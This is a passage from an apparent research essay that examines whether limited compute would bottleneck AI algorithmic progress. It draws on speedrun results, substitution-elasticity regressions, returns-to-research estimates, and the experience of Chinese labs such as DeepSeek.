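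The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of what people discover with little compute. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the shortest time. One early record-setting run introduced Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters. A reader of Byrnes's essay estimated that Muon gave about a twofold gain, as large as the gain from replacing SGD with AdamW.

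Muon was discovered on a tiny model and carried over to much larger ones. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, but had to add a clipping step to keep training stable at that scale. Studies of Muon at several scales, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, find that it hardly changes how fast the loss falls with compute, so its gain should stay about the same as models grow.

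Not every speedrun record reflects an improvement that could carry over to large models. The contest measures time, so participants also gain from faster software, and one update to a standard programming library cut the time by 9%. Another reader's analysis finds that progress on the same small model has slowed. Each doubling of the number of records cut the training time by 43% up to about the twelfth record, and by 31% after that.

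Other ideas fail when labs try them at scale. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). His remark implies that a lab can't rely on small trials alone, but it doesn't show how large the confirming trials have to be. We also don't know what share of promising ideas fail in this way. If nine in ten do, a thousandfold increase in researchers would mostly add to the number of ideas waiting for large trials. That backlog would be much less of a problem if half fail and the failures show up at 1% of full scale.

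Some ideas look useless at small scale but succeed later. In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. In reasoning training, the model works through problems at length and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. Epoch AI thinks both would plausibly have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2, although researchers could have thought of them then. One reason, according to Forethought, is that reasoning training has nothing to reward until the model can solve some of the problems. Several studies also find that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

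These two cases are weaker evidence for a compute bottleneck than they first appear. Confirming the ideas required a capable model, but most of the compute for such a test goes into pretraining the model, which a lab does only once. Researchers can then try many kinds of further training on the pretrained model with a small fraction of that compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the labs would still have their large models to experiment on. However, reasoning training has since come to use a lot of compute itself, so newer versions of it may need large trials.

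### Better data as a rival explanation

Some of the progress may come from better training data rather than from new algorithms or scale. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that growth in compute doesn't explain, because most of them come from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and they pay specialist companies large sums for human-written data. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible and adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can.

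In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea using one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the recipes on the collections, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data raised scores by 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe raised them by 3.7.

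Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold. As in the MIT experiments, separate gains add up to less than one would expect.

Better data may help large models less than small ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. They also think the main contribution of newer recipes was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that contribution. A study cited by Gundlach and colleagues, covering 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, reports a tenfold gain for its own new dataset but finds most common web datasets within a factor of three of one another.

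Better data also can't explain much of the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, and as Byrnes points out, better training data helps only slightly with that. It helps much more with benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so it better explains the newer estimates, which use such benchmarks.

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster implementation and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to the right total, and Byrnes has never trained a language model. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a 700-fold fall in the time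 needed to reach GPT-2's loss entirely to algorithmic progress, whereas Byrnes's factors for algorithms, implementation and data multiply to only 100.

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. He relies on a paper by Gundlach and colleagues, and a reader objected that it tested only six innovations when recent Chinese models contain dozens. Gundlach replied that the innovations the paper leaves out, such as Muon, fall outside the period it covers.

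The same reader pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. Gopher matches two families of open models from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning, using about a tenth of the compute, and its developers described no new algorithm that would obviously explain this. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody has trained Gopher's design on the other models' data to separate the two explanations.

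If data is the main source of progress, labour may replace compute more easily than the history of architectures suggests. Developers can pay experts to write new material, which takes no experiments. Patel and Han mention the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could find many of the improvements in web data by trial and error, training models on different selections of the data and comparing the results. Such trials take compute, but each can be fairly small.

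Small trials can also mislead labs about which training data to use. In Patel and Han's experiments, the Pile, a large and varied collection, did much worse than a small collection of web pages linked by Reddit users, but they expect the order to reverse in larger models. Forethought cites a paper which finds that filtering data helps when compute is scarce, but that not filtering at all is best when there is enough compute. A lab that chose its data only by small trials might discard text that its largest model could have used.

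## Statistical estimates of how well researchers can substitute for compute

Training experiments can show how much an innovation is worth at different scales, but not how many extra researchers would make up for a shortage of chips. Labs' hiring and spending provide some evidence on this, because labs choose between researchers and chips as their relative price changes. Whitfill and Wu used ten years of these choices at leading AI companies to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution. They found that researchers could easily replace compute when the input was measured as raw compute, but not at all when it was measured as near-frontier experiments.

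### How prices reveal σ

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations describes one lab in one year, and 11 of them are for DeepMind. Whitfill and Wu assume that a lab picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gives it the research effort it wants. With the CES formula, this implies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is experiment compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. On a graph of the two logarithms, σ is the slope of the line. Each lab has its own constant, so a permanent difference between labs, such as one doing more compute-hungry research than another, does not affect the slope.

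The fitted slope gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab with that elasticity buys about six times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute triples relative to its spending on wages. On this evidence, compute and staff are strong substitutes.

The other version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, xK/T. T is the compute the lab used to train its models that year, and x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. An experiment now costs rT/x, so it becomes more expensive as models grow. The equation gains a term:

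ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
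|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is true of the near-frontier column, but the estimate for raw compute drops to 0.89, which is below 1, where the inputs are complements. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.13. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

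The last row deals with a possible confounder. If researchers became more productive for some unrelated reason, their pay and use of compute might both rise, which would look like a response to prices in the regression. Local wages for skilled workers affect what a lab must pay but should not affect how it does research, so Whitfill and Wu used them to isolate the part of the price change that came from outside the lab. This method works well for raw compute. For near-frontier experiments, local wages predict the price ratio only weakly once the regression accounts for training compute, so the check adds little.

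The near-frontier estimate, which implies perfect complements, is also imprecise. Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data and obtained a standard error of 0.42, which puts the top of the 95% interval at about 0.7. The data are therefore consistent with both a σ of zero and the factory estimate that Erdil and Barnett borrowed, under which unlimited labour could still make research several times faster.

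### Why the definition reverses the result

Both regressions describe the same budgets. If a lab roughly follows historical trends, its experiment compute and its largest training run each grow fivefold a year, its staff doubles, pay stays flat and compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold. Its compute bill then grows 3.3-fold a year and its wage bill twofold, so compute takes a rising share of the budget.

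Whether compute and researchers look like substitutes or complements depends on how the compute input is defined. Raw compute has become cheaper and labs have spent a larger share on it, as firms do with a substitute. But a near-frontier experiment needs five times as much compute as a year earlier and costs 3.3 times as much. If the input is defined as these experiments, labs have spent a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, as firms do with a complement.

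The estimate therefore depends on how fast the compute needed for a useful experiment has grown. The table shows the σ implied by the same trends under four assumptions about that growth rate.

| One unit of the compute input | Compute per unit, each year | Units per employee, each year | Price relative to wages, each year | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, adjusted for better algorithms | falls 2.8-fold | rise 7-fold | falls 4.2-fold | 1.4 |
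| Raw compute | constant | rise 2.5-fold | falls 1.5-fold | 2.3 |
| Experiment that grows as fast as those behind published innovations | rises 2.5-fold | constant | rises 1.7-fold | 0 |
| Experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run | rises 5-fold | halve | rises 3.3-fold | 0.6 |

The estimate in the raw-compute row is close to the regression's 2.58, so the trends are a fair summary of the data. The third row uses the growth rate that Peter Barnett found in published papers. If the true rate is between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold, no valid σ fits the trends, because labs would have bought more experiments per employee even as experiments became more expensive relative to staff. Something other than prices must then have increased labs' demand for compute.

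That is a danger for the whole method, because the regression on raw compute attributes the rise in compute per employee to prices alone. If σ is 0.71, prices can account for only a small part of that rise, as the long-run trends showed. Anyone who accepts that value for raw compute needs another explanation for the rest, such as researchers learning that larger models are worth the expense. The near-frontier definition provides one by assuming that labs needed more compute per experiment as their models grew.

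#### The case for each definition

Whitfill and Wu note that the data for the raw-compute version are better. Barnett's evidence also counts against the assumption that experiments need a fixed fraction of frontier compute, since the compute behind each innovation grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. The factor x drops out of the equation only if it stays constant, and it may have risen, because researchers have learned a lot about extrapolation since 2014. If they can now learn from an experiment at 0.1% of full scale what used to take 1%, labs can run ten times as many useful experiments as the formula implies.

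In favour of the near-frontier version, Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression should leave the price coefficient unchanged. Instead it fell from 2.58 to about zero. A good argument of this kind requires measuring experiment compute separately from training compute, which they did not do.

Better algorithms further complicate the choice. Readers of the study pointed out that a lab with more efficient algorithms can train a model of given ability with less compute, so its experiments need less compute too. If experiments on models of fixed ability are informative enough, software progress raises both inputs even without new chips, and σ does not determine a fixed ceiling. Under the near-frontier definition, this gain cancels out unless the lab pauses work on improving its largest model and puts the saved compute into experiments.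 Parker Whitfill accepted the point for raw compute.

Data on labs whose experiment budgets and final runs diverged could distinguish between the definitions. If raw compute is the right input, a lab's compute per employee should depend on prices and not on the size of its largest run. If near-frontier experiments are the right input and σ is near zero, compute per employee should rise almost in proportion to the largest run, and a lab that stopped enlarging its final runs should have much less need for chips. OpenAI shrank its final run in 2025 and kept buying compute for development. This is only weak evidence for raw compute, because it covers a single year at a single lab, and the company was also moving into reasoning training, which created a new use for experiments. Records of how large an experiment had to be before researchers trusted its result would be more direct evidence, because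 they would show which row of the table is most accurate.

### How the constant ratio shapes the estimates

No lab had published its experiment compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it from training compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year. They call experiment compute their coarsest variable and warn that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" because of it.

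If K is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments is always x/3, so one of the two inputs whose substitution the regression is meant to measure never changes. The left side of the equation, ln(K/H), becomes ln T − ln H − ln 3, which puts training compute on both sides. The regression holds T fixed, so only headcount can vary on the left side. The estimate of σ is then the percentage by which headcount falls, for a given amount of training compute, when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that headcount rose by 0.1%, so it provides very little information about experiments.

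It also explains why the near-frontier regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, and why adding training compute changed the price coefficient so much. Whichever definition is right, a variable that is built into the quantity being explained will account for much of the variation otherwise attributed to the other variables. The change in the coefficient therefore doesn't show that the raw-compute model is flawed.

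The trends in the table imply a near-frontier σ of 0.6, but the regression gives zero. σ appears in two of the equation's coefficients, the one on prices and the one on training compute. Whitfill and Wu take their estimate from the first and don't report the second, whereas the table assumes that the two agree. The coefficient on prices is hard to estimate because compute got cheaper as training runs grew. After accounting for training compute, little variation in prices remains, and much of it is guesswork. Random errors in a price series push its coefficient towards zero, so we would expect an estimate near zero even if σ were really 0.6.

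Later spending estimates differ sharply from the ratio of one to three. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other development compute as on final training runs, which is 27 times the earlier ratio. One reader calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Much of the spending described as training in the press report was probably for experiments.

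An error of this kind affects the estimates only if the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute changed over time, because each lab's constant absorbs an error that is the same every year. Hardly any data exist for the early years. If OpenAI's ratio fell tenfold between 2016 and 2024, which is compatible with Tom Davidson's guess that final runs once took far less than 10% of its compute, the implied σ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for near-frontier experiments and falls from 2.3 to 1.6 for raw compute. Either estimate would reach 1 only if the ratio had fallen about 60-fold, because with a smaller fall, spending on experiments would still have grown faster than wages. So the choice of definition probably does reverse the conclusion, even though neither estimate is reliable.

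### Headcounts, wages and chips

The rest of the data also have weaknesses. For example, the number of observations is slightly unclear, because the years listed for the four labs add up to 25 but the regressions use 27 observations.

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include product and operations staff as well as researchers. This doesn't matter if the proportions stayed constant, but AI companies have hired many people to sell and support their products since 2022. If the number of researchers grew only 1.6-fold a year while total staff doubled, the trends imply a σ of 2.8 for raw compute and 0.4 for near-frontier experiments, which widens the gap between the two estimates.

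Correcting errors in the wage data could bring the two estimates closer together. DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018 give total spending on staff, but they cover at most 13 observations. For the other observations, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. If shares made up a growing part of researchers' pay, total pay rose faster than they estimated. If pay rose 30% a year instead of staying flat, the trends would imply values of 1.4 and 0.7.

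They used cloud GPU rental prices as the price of compute, and guessed which chips each lab was using each year. If they guessed wrong about when OpenAI moved to a new generation of chips, their data would include a price change that never happened. Rental prices may also be a poor guide to DeepMind's costs, since its parent company, Google, designs its own chips.

The method also works only if each lab had its preferred mix of staff and compute every year. A lab hiring as fast as it can may still have fewer researchers than it wants at the going wage, and a lab waiting for chips has less compute than it wants at the going price. Both shortages were probably worst in the last few years of the data, when the labs were growing fastest.

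### An estimate from published models

An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), did not use prices. It examined how the performance of published computer vision models depended on the compute and the people behind them. The study covered 151 models from 2012 to 2021 and used a neural network to estimate each team's skill from its members' publication records. Among models published around the same time, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with about 0.3% faster progress.

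The estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, cluster tightly around 1 and are slightly higher for the tasks with the most data. They also imply that a cost-minimising lab would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute. That is far below the share at today's AI companies, but several times the 6% or so that US universities spend on equipment in science and engineering.

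The study usefully measures results and not just purchases. But each observation is a finished model, and a bigger model usually scores higher even without a new idea. The estimate may therefore describe how compute and skill combine to produce a good score rather than better algorithms. The equation for σ is also an approximation, accurate only when σ is near 1. The study is good evidence that a σ of 1 fits these data, but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.6 at a language-model lab.

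### Returns to research at OpenAI

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated a different quantity, the returns to research, r. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, and progress can feed on itself only if it is above 1. Their model of progress is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and F is the research input that compute and labour together produce. The exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, F^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that r = λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

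For OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT, Ho and Whitfill put the annual growth of compute at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85. These are continuous rates, equivalent to 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year. They weight the inputs by their shares of spending, with compute at 0.67:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This return applies when both research labour and compute grow. If the stock of chips is fixed and σ is 1, the return falls to a third of that value, about 0.32. Doubling research labour would then eventually raise efficiency by about 25%, which would supply far too few extra AI researchers to double research labour again.

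Whitfill and Wu show that how much of the 0.96 applies when compute is fixed depends on σ. If σ is above 1, a growing automated workforce eventually makes compute unimportant and the full 0.96 applies, which is too close to 1 to tell whether progress would explode or gradually slow down. If σ is exactly 1, the figure is 0.32. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits total research input, and progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

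#### Do the assumptions hold?

The weight of 0.67 relies on the assumption that labs buy inputs in competitive markets until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a firm fails to do this, its budget still reflects how useful it believes each input is. Ho and Whitfill's range for the compute share, 59% to 75%, gives labour-only returns between 0.40 and 0.23. Besiroglu and colleagues inferred the share from results instead of budgets, and the middle of their range is about 36%. With that weight, the return is 1.09 when both inputs grow and 0.70 when only labour does. But if labs couldn't get all the chips they wanted at the market price, compute was worth more to them than its share of spending suggests, and the true labour-only return is lower than 0.32.

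The formula also assumes steady progress. If progress is speeding up, research input is growing faster than needed to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and the simple ratio understates r. For example, if the rate of progress doubles over three years and β is about 1, r is about 1.16 instead of 0.96. Reasoning models may have caused such an acceleration. Even then, the labour-only figure would rise only to about 0.4.

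The rate of progress matters more. Anson Ho's later best guess for Epoch AI, that efficiency grows tenfold each year, would double both results, to 2.0 and 0.67. Labour alone would reach a return of 1 only if efficiency grew about 31-fold a year, which is within Ho's 80% interval but well above the estimates based on statistical models.

Ho and Whitfill also divide the progress of a whole field by the inputs of one company. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and competitors, and research outside the leading labs has probably grown more slowly than research inside them. Counting this outside research would lower the measured growth of research input and raise r. If total input grew half as fast as OpenAI's, r would be 1.9 and the labour-only return 0.64. Ho and Whitfill mention that ideas from outside the large labs may be less likely to work at frontier scale, which would make this correction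 smaller.

Chan and colleagues point out that growth in training compute may bias r in the opposite direction, because innovations that depend on scale would yield smaller gains if training compute were fixed. They also list omissions that make r too low, such as improvements in post-training and the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### Estimates from 2026

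The economics papers of 2026 bring the estimate of r slightly closer to 1 but don't add a new measurement of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, put growth at threefold a year for efficiency, staff and experiment compute. Because the three rates are equal, r is exactly 1 whatever the spending shares. They warn that this leaves out the compute labs now use to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, current returns are lower, unless progress has sped up to match.

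Tadepalli's estimate, which counts only staff as research input, corresponds to an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If we add OpenAI's compute growth with a weight of two thirds, Tadepalli's efficiency rate gives an r of 0.80 when both compute and labour grow, and 0.27 when only labour grows. The paper's σ, set at 0.61 with a range from 0 to 0.83, describes substitution between research tasks, not between researchers and compute. Tadepalli took the value from an Epoch AI model of automation, partly because the evidence on research compute ranges from perfect complements to substitutes.

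Chan and colleagues use higher estimates of returns, between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill obtained by measuring research effort through publications in three fields of AI. In a calculation that ignores limits on compute and uses average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. If σ is 1 and labour has a weight of one third, the effective λ drops to 0.47 and the return to 0.46, so the acceleration disappears.

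Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to detect a self-sustaining acceleration without knowing σ. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's scale of model capability raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since the company released its first coding agent. This is equivalent to 9% a point, and the engineers probably overstated the effect. A shortage of experiment compute would lower this percentage over time, as extra AI labour added less to research. But the percentage has been rising while labs' compute has also grown several-fold a year, so we can't infer from it how soon the gains would shrink if the supply of chips stopped growing.

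## Labs with less compute and labs with more AI labour

It is hard to tell from labs' budgets how well compute and labour can substitute for each other, partly because each lab's compute and staff grew together. The two have diverged somewhat in two cases. Chinese companies have skilled researchers but far fewer chips than their American rivals, and by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading labs, which added labour much faster than hiring could. If experiments are the main limit on progress, the Chinese labs should have worse algorithms, whereas if labour is the main limit, progress should have sped up once AI took over much of the coding.

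### How far behind are labs with less compute?

The leading Chinese labs mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of how far behind these labs are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears.

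Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capability scale. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. All these figures leave out models that closed labs haven't released, so the true lags may be longer.

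According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

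A shortage of chips can't be the only reason labs fall behind. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but its Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release, much further than Kimi.

### How large a lag should we expect?

Suppose all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any given date and differ only in training compute. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute will then reach each level of capability later, by the time it takes the leaders' effective compute to grow tenfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the expected lag is

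ln(10) / ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

On private benchmarks, the labs with less compute are about nine months behind the leaders, so their methods seem about as good. On public benchmarks they are only about five months behind, which would make their methods roughly three times as efficient as the leaders'. Both results assume that these labs' final training runs are smaller in the same proportion as their budgets. If the runs are only five times smaller, their methods are somewhat worse than the leaders' on private benchmarks and 1.6 times as efficient on public ones.

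Even the less favourable result is good for labs that can run so few experiments. If compute has a weight of two thirds in the production function, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' experiment compute, the same number of researchers and no way of learning from anyone else would have 18% of the leaders' research input at σ = 0.71, 22% at σ = 1 and 27% at σ = 1.5. If the returns to research are about 1, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, its algorithms would end up four to six times less efficient than the leaders'. Its training runs would also be smaller, and the two disadvantages together would put it 16 to 18 months behind.

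The actual lags are about half that or less. Either experiment compute matters less than labs' budgets suggest, or the smaller labs get much of their progress from other people's experiments.

### DeepSeek under export controls

The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that has developed influential methods while the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions began in October 2022, but DeepSeek started with resources from High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. High-Flyer does computerised trading, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that firms in this business often run their own data centres. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2023 interview that the stock of chips had grown from 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then to 10,000.

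Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with two widely noted innovations. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the record a model keeps of earlier words, so the model needs less memory to run. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts the same problem several times and learns from how the attempts compare, so the lab doesn't have to train a second model to judge them. Both methods save computing resources, as one would expect from researchers who are short of them.

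MLA began with one young researcher's personal interest in an alternative design. According to *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋* (姚, 2026), which draws on Liang's earlier interviews, DeepSeek then formed a team that took months to make the idea work. Liang also said that the company directs resources to an idea once it shows promise. So the idea came from a person with time to think, but DeepSeek still had to find the compute to develop it.

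DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, is harder to interpret. Raschka finds that it was 130 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. If efficiency improves threefold a year, 130 days of normal progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.5. But DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's release that training a model to reason at length was worth trying, which OpenAI had found out at its own expense.

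#### What Liang said about compute

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for it to the article's reporters. Software transcribed the recording, and a note in the file warns that names and numbers may be wrong.

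Liang, DeepSeek's founder, blames the gap with American labs almost entirely on compute. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes Liang telling a meeting that even the differences in talent come from compute. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, and Liang put its compute at a twentieth of what American labs use. That fraction is probably too high if the comparison is with OpenAI, which by Epoch AI's estimates had the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Liang gave inconsistent estimates of the lag in the same meeting, ranging from 6–12 months to two years.

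Most of these complaints are about the size of the final training run. Liang said that the world's largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, while China's largest have only tens of billions. He said that training a model of the larger size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting any used for research. 李 and 温 report that Liang had seen no sign that models stop improving as they get larger. DeepSeek had run out of chips to make them larger.

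In the excerpts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), however, Liang says that research on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before answering, uses very few chips and mainly needs ideas. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that employees can spend at least half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available. Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips and had good reason to stress a shortage, so his remark that some research needs very few chips is stronger evidence than his remarks about the shortage.

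The numbers support that distinction. 20,000 chips, each running at 40% of an H100's top speed, could repeat the reported experiments behind the median 2024 innovation in Peter Barnett's list in about four hours. If failures and later tests raise the compute needed a hundredfold, each innovation would occupy all the chips for about 17 days, and with that many chips DeepSeek could develop around 20 a year. It had less than half as many when it developed MLA and GRPO, but it needed only a few successes. This fits Barnett's inference that export controls alone would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

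DeepSeek is also a single lab that became famous because it succeeded. Other labs with as few chips developed nothing comparable, and a fair test would have to count them too.

### Learning from other labs' experiments

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for the shortfall by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

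Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute can out-invent the leaders. A lab short of compute has more reason to gamble on unusual designs, since a failed gamble wastes less compute when the training run is small. But the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. These labs also had more money to hire researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is still about twofold after adjusting for prices in China. The labs with the most chips therefore probably have the strongest researchers as well, and we can't tell how much of their lead comes from each. Liang disagrees about the talent and says that Chinese and American researchers are essentially the same people.

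Copying is easier than inventing because a follower knows which idea works. It can skip most of the tests the original lab ran on ideas that failed. It also learns from published papers, gossip and staff who change employers. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement, though this is only word of mouth.

But leading labs copy too, particularly from labs that publish their models, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that when other firms in the same technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold difference in spending, the gain would be less than twofold, although market value is a poor proxy for algorithmic efficiency. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their development compute on things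 other than final runs, so copying has not removed their need for experiments.

#### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably helps the smaller labs most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, whereas distilling the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion.

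How much compute this saves depends on what the student model has to do. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%, but 49% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs across a broad range of skills by a factor of several, but less than ten.

That guess could explain the whole difference between the expected lag of 10 months and the five-month lag on public benchmarks. It also fits the longer lag on private benchmarks, since distilled models tend to do best on the tests their developers had in mind. If so, part of the smaller labs' apparent efficiency comes from compute that Anthropic or OpenAI paid for, and their algorithms are no better than the leaders'.

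Epoch AI concludes that these labs probably can't fully overcome a tenfold shortage of compute, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning might change that. But Epoch AI is asking who can compete at the frontier, and a lab can fall behind there because its final training run is too small, even if it always has enough compute for experiments.

The Chinese labs show that a company can keep its algorithms close to the best without running many near-frontier experiments itself, but not that the field as a whole could do without those experiments. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also been limited to DeepSeek's chips, DeepSeek would have had less to learn from. This matters for an intelligence explosion because a lab whose automated researchers have moved far ahead of everyone else has no other lab to learn from.

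### Academic groups

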